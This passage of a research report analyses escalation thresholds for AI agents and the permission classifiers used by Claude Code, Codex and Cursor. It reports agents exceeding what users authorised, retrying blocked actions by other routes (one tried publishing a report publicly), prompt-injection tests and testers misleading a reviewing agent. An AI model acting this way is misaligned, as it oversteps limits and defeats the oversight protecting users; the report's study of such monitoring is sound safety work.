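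Neither change alone had much effect on Qwen. More reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less. The runs with extra reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so small differences in the table may be noise.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) appeared to solve the problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the Qwen model on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice at least 98% of the time on every dataset, including the film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training.

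However, the hint included the model's accuracy, which an agent in real use usually doesn't know. Without it, the share of right choices fell to about 84% on the two datasets tested. Training had taught the model to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own accuracy, so it made up a figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that. At high cost ratios the made-up figure did no harm. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, and any figure in that range leads to escalation. If an error costs four times as much, the threshold is 75%, so the exact figure matters, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

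### Thresholds without a price on errors

Some operators can't say what an error costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) treats this as the normal situation and replaces costs with limits on how many cases the system may reject.

A risk-coverage curve shows what each limit would mean. Coverage is the share of decisions the agent makes alone, and risk is the error rate among them. The agent with 100 past decisions in the previous section gives three points on the curve:

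| Threshold | Decisions made alone | Errors among them | Escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 7 (14%) | 50 |
| 0.70 | 80 | 19 (24%) | 20 |
| None | 100 | 32 (32%) | 0 |

An operator who can tolerate a 15% error rate would choose 0.90. One whose reviewer has time for only 20 escalations would choose 0.70. Because the curve uses actual outcomes, the scores don't need to be calibrated.

Choosing a threshold still implies a judgment about how many reviews it is worth doing to avoid one error, even if nobody writes it down. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 saves 30 reviews but lets through 12 more errors, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth less than two and a half reviews.

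If the operator does have prices for reviews and errors, it can calculate the total cost at each threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation, where language models label posts and videos and pass doubtful ones to people. They priced a review from the reviewer's time and wages, and an error from the business lost when customers leave over undetected mistakes. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. They tried thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70 on held-out data, and the best one was consistently close to 0.5.

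For a calibrated score, the cost rule would give 0.36. One reason for the difference may be the paper's cost formula, which adds the cost of every error that gets through and also subtracts the cost of every error a reviewer catches. This counts each error twice, which favours escalation and affects the reported savings. For gpt-4o-mini on text, the reported costs are $38 for the trained confidence score, $132 for the best simple score and $127 for never escalating. If each error counts once, the paper's figures imply about $123 for the trained score and $219 for the simple one. The trained score still costs much less than the simple one, but only about $4 less than never escalating, because escalation can't save much when a review costs nearly two thirds as much as an error.

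Another option is to cap the share of harmful actions that the threshold misses and accept however many false alarms follow. This is called a Neyman-Pearson threshold, after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. They proved in 1933 that, for any cap on misses, a threshold on the likelihood ratio gives the fewest false alarms. This ratio is how many times more often a given pattern of evidence occurs among harmful actions than among harmless ones. In practice, an operator with 20 known harmful actions and a cap of 10% would set the risk threshold to escalate at least 18 of them.

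Setting the threshold by a target miss rate doesn't require assigning values to errors or knowing the base rate of harmful actions, so it suits harms that are rare and hard to value. But it doesn't limit the number of escalations, and the estimated miss rate is only as reliable as the sample. If 2 of 20 known harmful actions fall below the threshold, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 28%.

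### Conformal thresholds

Conformal risk control also sets the threshold from labelled past cases, but it adds a correction for small samples that makes a formal guarantee possible. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply it to agents that operate a phone. A model gives each proposed tap, swipe or typed entry a risk score, and the user chooses a risk budget, such as 1%. The threshold is the highest one for which

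(harmful past steps that would have run + 1) ÷ (all past steps + 1) ≤ risk budget.

With 999 past steps and a budget of 1%, the threshold can rise as long as no more than nine harmful steps would have run. With fewer than 99 past steps, the added 1 alone exceeds the budget, so no threshold qualifies.

In return, the expected share of new steps that are harmful and run without review is no higher than the budget, however poor the risk score is. With a poor score, the system has to stop more harmless steps to stay within the budget.

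Feng and colleagues' formula divides the number of harmful autonomous actions by all proposed steps, including the ones the system stops, although they describe a 1% budget as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful. If an agent proposes 1,000 steps and runs 400, 10 of which are harmful, it meets the 1% budget even though 2.5% of the steps it ran were harmful. In the example at the start of this report, only 1% of proposed actions were harmful, so an agent could run nearly everything and still meet a 1% budget. The budget has to be well below this base rate to have much effect.

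A system that keeps to its budget can still cause more harm than the alternatives. On 150 deliberately harmful phone tasks, CORA's harm rate was 4.4%, while an agent called AutoGLM had a rate of 3.6% with no safeguard. But CORA scored 80%, against AutoGLM's 44%, on a measure of whether the system intervened correctly in each task.

The guarantee assumes that past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change the probabilities, as with cards from one deck. *CARE* (2026), which applies the method to medical summaries, states this assumption in its theorem. An agent's work breaks the assumption because steps within one task depend on each other, apps change their layouts, and attackers look for whatever the score doesn't detect. Feng and colleagues split their past data into blocks to reduce the dependence between steps, and propose giving more weight to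 past cases from apps that are now in common use.

In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds under changing conditions for agents facing prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. They set a budget of 2% for attacks that get through. As they gradually added noise to the risk score, the rate under a fixed threshold rose from 1.7% to 5.7%, while recalculating the threshold along the way kept it between 0.1% and 0.5%. When they removed the attackers' exact wording, on which the score depended heavily, the recalculated thresholds still met the budget, but only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless values. Recalculating also requires new cases with known outcomes, which an operator may not have until some time after an attack begins.

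A related method, conformal decision theory, adjusts the threshold as outcomes arrive, so it doesn't need assumptions about how cases are distributed. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses it to control average risk over the long run, though results in a single week can still be very bad.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how good the reviewer is at a particular kind of case. Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time on both tax questions and questions about a customer's tone. If the reviewer gets 99% of the tax questions right but only 75% of the tone questions, the agent should escalate the tax questions and answer the tone questions itself, even though both kinds have the same confidence score.

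Learning to defer addresses this by training the escalation rule on people's decisions as well as the model's. The rule learns to escalate when a person is likely to do better by enough to justify asking them. Early versions trained the model and the rule together, while later ones train only the rule, which suits operators who rent a model they can't change. Both need training data that includes the reviewers' own decisions, so the rule may no longer fit if the reviewers change.

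A more sophisticated rule is not always cheaper. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, compared several on one task: deciding when an expert should check a model's daily prediction of whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. A missed warm day cost 100 times as much as a review and a false alarm cost three times as much. These were the average costs per day, in units of one review:

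| Rule | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Chow's confidence rule | 0.416 |
| Trained estimate of the model's error risk | 0.567 |
| No reviews, with the model's own cut-off adjusted for costs | 0.596 |
| Two versions of learning to defer | 1.048 and 1.310 |

The trained estimate ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869) but still led to higher costs. It had to distinguish risks just above 1% from those just below, with only 1,195 training examples. The test put learning to defer at a disadvantage because it used simplified versions that learned from simulated experts who were right 90% of the time. The trained estimate beat Chow's rule with six of 12 other prediction models. On this evidence, an operator with a well-calibrated score could reasonably start with Chow's rule.

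Yu and colleagues also applied their system to ten other river stations. A check for unfamiliar inputs flagged every case at all ten, so the system sent everything to a reviewer. That policy had the lowest loss at eight of the stations, but this result assumes that reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

### Why one threshold is not enough

Most agents can do many different things, and errors in them have very different costs. With a $5 review, the cost rule might give a customer-service agent these thresholds:

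| Action | Cost of an error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | $6 | 0.17 |
| Pay a refund | $100 | 0.95 |
| Delete customer records | $50,000 | 0.9999 |

If the operator uses a threshold of 0.95 for every action, the agent escalates a lookup at a confidence of 0.90, and the company pays $5 to avoid an average loss of 60 cents. The agent also deletes customer records at a confidence of 0.96, with an average loss of $2,000. A compromise between the three thresholds would still be wrong for at least two of the actions.

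An error costs less if the action can be reversed, which lowers the threshold. If the company keeps a backup and can restore the records for $200, the threshold for deletion falls from 0.9999 to 0.975. An operator can therefore reduce escalations by making actions easier to undo, without making the agent more accurate.

Even a yes-or-no prediction can need two thresholds, one for each answer. In the salmon example, a reviewer should check a prediction of a safe day if the chance of error is above 1%, because the error would be a missed warm day. A prediction of a warm day needs checking only if the chance of error is above 33%, because the error would be a false alarm, which does less harm.

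*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order in which people review a system's answers should depend on risk, but also on what a review can fix and how much effort it takes. Escalating a risky decision does little good if the reviewer can't check it. In the paper's test, with time to review 20% of answers, ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value were nearly tied on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. Ranking by review value did better on another measure, but that result depends on the paper's assumptions about what reviewers can fix.

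A single budget for missed events can fail in the same way as a single threshold. Rahman and colleagues looked at the separate values, or fields, in an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient, the body text and the password. Outside text can properly influence the body of an email but should never choose its recipient. Fields that set a target, such as a recipient or a payment account, made up about 12% of the total. If an operator allows 1% of all fields to be compromised and every failure is in a target field, about 8% of target fields are compromised (1% ÷ 0.12), even though the overall rate is within budget. On one benchmark, only 2.9% of all fields were compromised, against a budget of 10%, yet the system let through every target field that was attacked.

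They set a separate conformal threshold and budget for each type of field. Across eight kinds of change in the attack or the model, thresholds set in advance for each field type always kept target fields within a 2% budget, while a single conformal threshold did so about 58% of the time. But the separate thresholds were also stricter, and blocked or changed 31% of harmless fields, compared with 16% under the single threshold. When the system simply rejected flagged calls, agents completed 10% of their tasks instead of 27%. These figures come from replayed recordings, so the agents could not recover by trying another way.

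Setting separate thresholds also leaves less data for each one. Passwords and other credentials were so rare that Rahman and colleagues had only about 91 examples, even after combining the records of all six models. They needed about 300 examples without a failure to show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of such fields are compromised. They grouped credentials with targets and commands, and the group had enough data for a 1% budget. But the budget then applies to the group's average, so credentials can again fail more than 1% of the time while the group stays within budget.

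### Pricing rare, severe harms

The cost rule is hardest to use when mistakes are most expensive. If a mistake could cost $1 million and a review costs $5, the threshold is 0.999995. To check that an agent's decisions at that confidence level are wrong no more than five times in a million, an operator would need about 600,000 of them without an error. An operator is unlikely to have that much evidence for any agent's confidence score, so in practice the rule means escalating every such action, which the operator could do from a list of those actions without using the score.

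Harms in the middle range are more difficult, because the price can change the decision. It may help to turn the rule around and ask how costly an error would have to be before a review is worthwhile:

break-even cost of error = cost of review ÷ (1 − p).

At a confidence of 0.999, escalating is worthwhile if an error would cost more than $5,000. People who can't agree whether a leaked document would cost $20,000 or $2 million can still agree that it would cost more than $5,000, so they can decide to escalate without a more precise estimate.

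Past errors are a poor guide to the average cost of an error when a few errors cause most of the harm. Suppose that 999 errors in 1,000 cost $10 each and one costs $100,000. The average is about $110, which gives a threshold of 0.95. But an operator who has recorded 500 errors has a 61% chance of having seen no $100,000 error. In that case, the operator would estimate the average at $10 and set the threshold at 0.50.

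The cost of an error also varies from case to case. *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001), Elkan's summary of his work with Zadrozny, argues that a system often has to estimate the cost of a mistake for each example, just as it estimates the probability. Agent designs often use one fixed figure instead. Bachar and colleagues name this as a limitation of their own method, since real costs vary with the severity of the content and the skill of the reviewer. Their figure also covers only what the company loses when customers leave, so the harm from a missed post doesn't affect the threshold if the people harmed aren't customers.

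When the harm from an error can only be roughly estimated, an operator can test whether changing the estimate changes which actions are escalated. Yu and colleagues call their 100-to-1 ratio illustrative, and repeated the analysis with a missed warm day counting as much as anywhere from 1 to 500 reviews. If the same actions are escalated across the plausible range, the exact estimate doesn't matter. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how much harm is worth a few minutes of a reviewer's time. An average may not settle that, because it treats one loss of $1 million like 10,000 losses of $100, and a small company might survive only the second.

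## How deployed agents decide when to stop and ask

The companies behind the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have published accounts of how their products decide when to involve a person, and none describes a numerical confidence threshold. Fixed lists settle the clear cases, and a second model with written instructions allows or blocks the rest. These designs still have thresholds, but they are set by which commands are on a list, how a prompt is worded, or how many refusals the system allows. An operator can't use the cost rule to set such a threshold at 0.95. To reduce misses, they have to rewrite an instruction and measure the effect.

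### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file edit and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains. In auto mode, released as a research preview in March 2026, software makes most of those decisions.

A proposed action passes through up to three tiers. The first allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, along with commands the user has approved in advance. The second allows edits inside the project folder, because the developer can inspect and undo them with version control. Everything else, including other shell commands, web requests and calls to external services, goes to a classifier model. This follows the logic of the cost rule, since actions whose errors would be minor and reversible skip the classifier, but the design assigns no numerical costs.

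The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removed the outputs because attackers can hide instructions in them. Putting both back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent exceeds what the user authorised while trying to help. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Without tool outputs, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

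The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a single yes or no, with an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it would block the action, the second stage reads the same input, reasons through the case and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested the stages on three sets of actions:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
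|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 810 of the 850 ordinary actions that the first would have blocked, but it also clears five or six of the 52 overeager ones. On these figures, adding the second stage raises d′ from about 2.9 to about 3.6, which means the classifier is better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. It also raises c from about −0.1 to about 0.8, which moves a nearly neutral criterion towards approval.

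The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from 9 misses among 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of cases (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so it may be an average over several runs. The sample also lacks dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and those may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force push, which overwrites shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

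Consent is also hard to judge when the agent delegates work to a second agent. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so any task looks authorised. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier before the handover, when it is still possible to tell that the agent, not the user, chose the task.

Anthropic later gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard uncommitted work. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions before and after these changes. Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. These rates aren't comparable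 with the 17%, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious.

### Rules in plain language

Most of the classifier's policy consists of sentences in ordinary English, which users can extend. Anthropic's documentation sets out how the different kinds of rule interact:

- Hard blocks apply whatever the user asks for. The built-in one covers sending data to untrusted destinations.
- Soft blocks cover destructive actions such as force pushes and production deployments.
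- Exceptions override soft blocks for routine patterns.
- A specific request from the user also overrides a soft block. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, but "force-push this branch" does.

A user can also set a boundary in conversation, for instance by telling the agent not to push code until they have reviewed it. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check and blocks actions that cross the boundary. But Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, and if this removes the message that set the boundary, the boundary no longer applies. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that denies the command.

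Other fixed rules send an action straight to a person. For example, a user can require approval for every command that begins with "git push", although the rule doesn't match a push that the agent writes in another form. Claude Code also has a built-in list of critical locations, such as the user's home directory. According to Anthropic, if the agent tries to delete one of these in a terminal session, the user has two minutes to start responding before Claude Code denies the command. Because an error here would be so serious, the cost rule would also send the decision to a person, almost regardless of the classifier's output.

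### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a project folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. An action that needs to leave the sandbox waits for the user's approval under manual approval, or goes to a separate Codex agent in Auto-review mode.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the flow with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the main agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times. The sandbox boundary is therefore the first threshold, and the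 reviewing agent never sees a harmful action that stays inside it.

Codex's reviewing agent has more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the main agent's messages and relevant tool outputs, though not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing context. This helps with cases like the unexplained job number but also exposes the reviewer to more text that could mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

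Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also has a mode called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier can open files before it decides, because a command to run a script may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains. They tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from internal sessions and on synthetic dangerous cases, and ran cases repeatedly. If it allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times, they treated the written policy as too vague and tightened it. A classifier that gave numerical scores would score such an action close to the threshold.

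The companies count blocks and interruptions in different ways:

| Product | What happened | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Classifier blocked an ordinary action | 0.4% | Actions by Anthropic employees |
| Claude Code at Gusto, a payroll company | Classifier blocked at least one action | about 10% | Sessions |
| Codex | Reviewing agent denied an action | 0.9% | Requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved |
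| Codex | Agent stopped and asked the user | 0.03% | All actions, including those in the sandbox |
| Cursor | Classifier blocked an action | about 4% | Actions that the classifier reviewed |
| Cursor | User had at least one interruption | about 7% | Chats |

Codex's 0.03% of actions and Cursor's 7% of sessions could reflect the same chance of interruption per session. If each Codex action independently had a 0.03% chance of causing an interruption, about 7% of sessions with 240 actions would include at least one. The blocking rates also measure different things. OpenAI's 0.9% approximates a false-alarm rate, provided the users were right to approve those actions. Cursor's 4% includes correct blocks, so a lower figure wouldn't necessarily be better.

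Miss rates are also hard to compare. Codex's reviewing agent missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, whereas Anthropic's 17% miss rate is for real ones. Codex's agent missed 0.7% of prompt injections in three categories of attack, but 9.8% when Trębacz and colleagues included other categories, such as destructive deletions. They consider most of those misses too minor to matter. Gomes and McPeak don't give a miss rate.

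Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex on the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review.

Much of that difference comes from the models. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, compared with 19% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, so we can't learn much from the test about how good its classifier is. Codex's reviewing agent cut successful attacks by about 70%. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a newer version, which could change the results.

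### Counting refusals

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor normally report a blocked action to the agent with an explanation. Claude Code and Codex also count blocks to decide when to stop the agent. Claude Code's limit is fixed at three blocks in a row or 20 in total per session. Auto mode then pauses, and the user has to approve or reject actions until an approval restarts it. Codex interrupts the current turn after three blocks in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

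A refusal count needs a low false-alarm rate. If Claude Code used only its first stage, which blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions, a session would reach 20 false alarms after about 235 actions. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. Three false alarms in a row should almost never happen by chance at that rate, but false alarms tend to come in groups. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. For example, it may keep blocking uploads to a company's own storage because nobody has listed that storage as trusted. Many of the escalations that the count triggers may therefore be unnecessary.

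In an unattended run, nobody is there to step in when the count reaches its limit. In March 2026, Anthropic's engineers wrote that Claude Code ended the run at that point. By November, according to the documentation, it instead refused the action and let the run continue, so the count no longer limits how many times an agent can try in these runs.

### A second attempt before anyone looks

When a block is sent back to the agent, a false alarm makes the agent lose one step instead of waiting for a person. At OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials.

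The miss rate for a single action can understate the chance that a harmful plan succeeds. Suppose an agent tries three ways of deleting the wrong data, and the classifier has a 17% chance of missing each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. If the first block were escalated to a person, they could stop the agent before it tried again.

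Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. A classifier that recognises one version of a deletion will probably recognise the next, so 43% is probably too high. But the agent receives the reason for each block and could use it to find a version that passes. Both companies tell the agent not to work around a refusal, but Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that training an agent to finish tasks pushes it to treat approval as another obstacle.

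Anthropic describes an incident of its own in which an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do. The upload had failed because of an ordinary error, but an agent could respond to a refusal in the same way.

The person's role changes too. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, and the user can allow one to be retried. Codex has a similar list, although its reviewing agent checks the retry and can deny it again. These lists let people correct false alarms, but they don't contain the harmful actions the classifier allowed.

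Auto mode also discourages Claude from stopping on its own initiative to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. This shifts Claude's implicit threshold for escalating, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured in other models, but Anthropic hasn't published by how much.

### Harm in real sessions

Error rates on test sets don't show whether people who use auto mode end up with less damage. Anthropic looked for evidence on this question in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

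Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested, but it doesn't give the number of sessions, so nobody else can calculate a margin of error.

The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it can't establish which mode causes less harm overall. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. At the published rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful. Anthropic hasn't published the real flagging rates, so either mode could have fewer seriously harmful sessions.

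Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. People who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Sessions in auto mode may have been longer, with more chances for something to go wrong, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids this self-selection but took place in an artificial environment.

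Anthropic was also measuring its own product, and a language model did the grading. The day after the results came out, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he believed auto mode was better than constant approval prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any classifier could stop one kind of attack, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests. The command looks like a normal part of the job, but the download tool is malicious.

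### Current defaults

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as the starting mode for Enterprise plans and for developers who pay through the API. By late November, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor started in auto mode on every plan if the software was up to date.

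Users who had already chosen another default keep it. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law still start with manual approval. Unattended runs in recent versions also start that way, and Claude Code then denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. Cursor has made Auto-review the default for new users.

OpenAI documents a stricter rule for some work outside coding. Codex's Computer Use feature lets the agent operate ordinary desktop applications. Requests for access to an application go directly to the user, even in Auto-review mode. The type of request determines this escalation, without a classifier.

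Anthropic has moved the other way, announcing in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Its published error rates and session comparison all come from Claude Code, where version control can undo many mistakes. An agent that sends emails or edits shared documents often has no equivalent, so the same miss rate could do more harm.

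## The trade-off between missed events and alert fatigue

A threshold that escalates more actions misses fewer harmful ones, but it also gives reviewers more to read, and most of the extra escalations are needless. After a long run of needless escalations, reviewers may scrutinize each one less, which is called alert fatigue (or, with coding agents, usually approval fatigue). If scrutiny declines far enough, a cautious threshold lets more harm through than a looser one.

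### When escalating less stops more harm

The hypothetical agent from earlier proposes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. Its operator has improved the scorer a little and can now choose between two thresholds. The stricter one escalates 9 harmful actions and 99 harmless ones, and the looser one escalates 7 and 20. Reviewers catch 60% of the harmful actions they see under the heavier load and 90% under the lighter one.

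| | Cautious threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations per day | 108 | 27 |
| Precision of escalations | 8% | 26% |
| Harmful actions that nobody reviews | 1 | 3 |
| Harmful actions that a reviewer approves | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Harmful actions stopped | 5.4 | 6.3 |

The cautious threshold adds 81 escalations a day, two of them for harmful actions, and the reviewers stop 1.2 of those two on average. But their hit rate on the other seven harmful actions drops from 90% to 60%, so they miss 2.1 more of those. Overall, they stop 0.9 fewer harmful actions a day.

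This comparison depends on the invented hit rates. If reviewers' hit rate stayed above 70% under the heavier load, the cautious threshold would stop more harm (the break-even point is 9 × 0.70 = 6.3). It is worse only if the extra work lowers their hit rate by more than 22% in relative terms.

An operator who tightens the threshold in small steps should stop when escalating 1% more harmful actions lowers reviewers' hit rate by 1%. To find that point, the operator has to measure the hit rate at more than one workload.

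These totals also give every harmful action the same weight. If one of the three that nobody reviews deletes a production database, the looser threshold could still be the worse choice.

### Base rates and workload

The precision of escalations depends on the base rate b, the threshold's hit rate h and its false-alarm rate f:

precision = (b × h) ÷ [(b × h) + (1 − b) × f]

The next table applies this formula to the two thresholds at different base rates, still with 1,000 actions a day.

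| Base rate | Cautious: escalations | Cautious: precision | Looser: escalations | Looser: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 50% | 88 | 79% |
| 1% | 108 | 8% | 27 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 101 | 0.9% | 21 | 3% |

If the operator switches to a better model and harmful actions fall from ten a day to one, the reviewers' workload under the cautious threshold hardly changes. Escalations fall only from 108 to 101 a day, because nearly all of them were already for harmless actions. But the number of escalations reviewers open for each harmful one rises from 12 to about 112. If needless escalations make reviewers less careful, switching to a safer agent could make them worse at reviewing. To keep precision at 8%, the operator would have to cut the threshold's false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% while still catching the same share of harmful actions.

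Average precision also overstates the benefit of a more cautious threshold. At a base rate of 1%, the cautious threshold has a precision of 8%, but only 2 of the 81 escalations it adds to those from the looser threshold are harmful, or 2.5%. Reviewers open about 40 more escalations for each extra harmful action they see.

### What a review is worth when reviewers make mistakes

The cost rule for setting a threshold assumed a reviewer who corrects every error. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches a share r of errors and never rejects a correct action. Acting still costs (1 − p) × cost of error on average, where p is the probability that the agent's decision is right, but escalating now costs more:

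expected cost of escalating = cost of review + (1 − p) × (1 − r) × cost of error

Escalating is cheaper when

p < 1 − [cost of review ÷ (r × cost of error)].

With a $5 review and a $100 error, the threshold falls as the reviewer gets worse:

| Share of errors the reviewer catches (r) | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.136 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 or less | Never escalate |

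A poor review costs as much as a good one but prevents less harm. At a confidence of 0.90, a $5 review by a perfect reviewer prevents an average of $10 in losses. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the same review prevents an average of $5 in losses, so the operator gains nothing by escalating.

An operator with weak reviewers can save money by escalating less, but improving the reviews can save far more. For example, if the agent acts alone on a decision with an 80% chance of being right, the average cost is $20. Escalating to a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors costs $22.28, so the operator saves $2.28 by letting the agent act. If the reviewer caught 90% of errors, escalating would cost only $7. That is $15.28 less than escalating to the weaker reviewer, which would justify spending a good deal on clearer information or more time for each review.

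The catch rate also depends on the threshold, because the threshold sets the workload. In the 1,000-action example, the 81 extra escalations cause reviewers to miss 2.1 harmful actions they would otherwise have stopped. At $100 each, that is $210 of harm, or about $2.60 per extra escalation, so each of those reviews costs about $7.60 rather than $5. An operator who ignores this could also keep moving the threshold back and forth. A catch rate of 60% gives a threshold of 0.92. If lowering the threshold lightens the load and the catch rate rises to 90%, the same formula gives 0.94.

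Reviewers who block correct actions reduce the value of escalation slightly further. If the reviewer who catches half of errors also rejects 5% of correct actions, and each of those rejections costs $20, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.88.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan put a tiring reviewer into a simulation, using his 125 coding actions. He had labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. He then assigned a cost to each outcome:

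| Label | Agent acts | Agent escalates |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Before Turan added fatigue, escalating everything gave the lowest total penalty, at least with Claude Haiku as the scorer. This is largely because escalating all 42 safe actions adds a penalty of 42, which is less than the penalty for letting a single action from the bottom row run. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio between the penalties would change the result.

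His simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity C. After that, the hit rate falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%:

hit rate at review ℓ = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, but catches 50% of dangerous actions by the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the threshold and measured the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because the agent ran them without asking or because the reviewer approved them. He counted an action as dangerous if it needed approval or should have been blocked.

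| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, safety rises and then falls as the escalation rate increases. Turan stresses that this shape follows from the fatigue curve he assumed. No person reviewed any of the actions, so the simulation isn't evidence that real reviewers behave this way. If reviewers tired more slowly, escalating every action could be the safest policy.

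The order of the actions also matters. If the dangerous ones had been spread evenly through the queue, the simulated reviewer would have let through about 61%, 52% and 36% of them under full escalation, based on the assumed curve. Turan's figures are somewhat higher, perhaps because more of the dangerous actions came late, when the reviewer was already tired.

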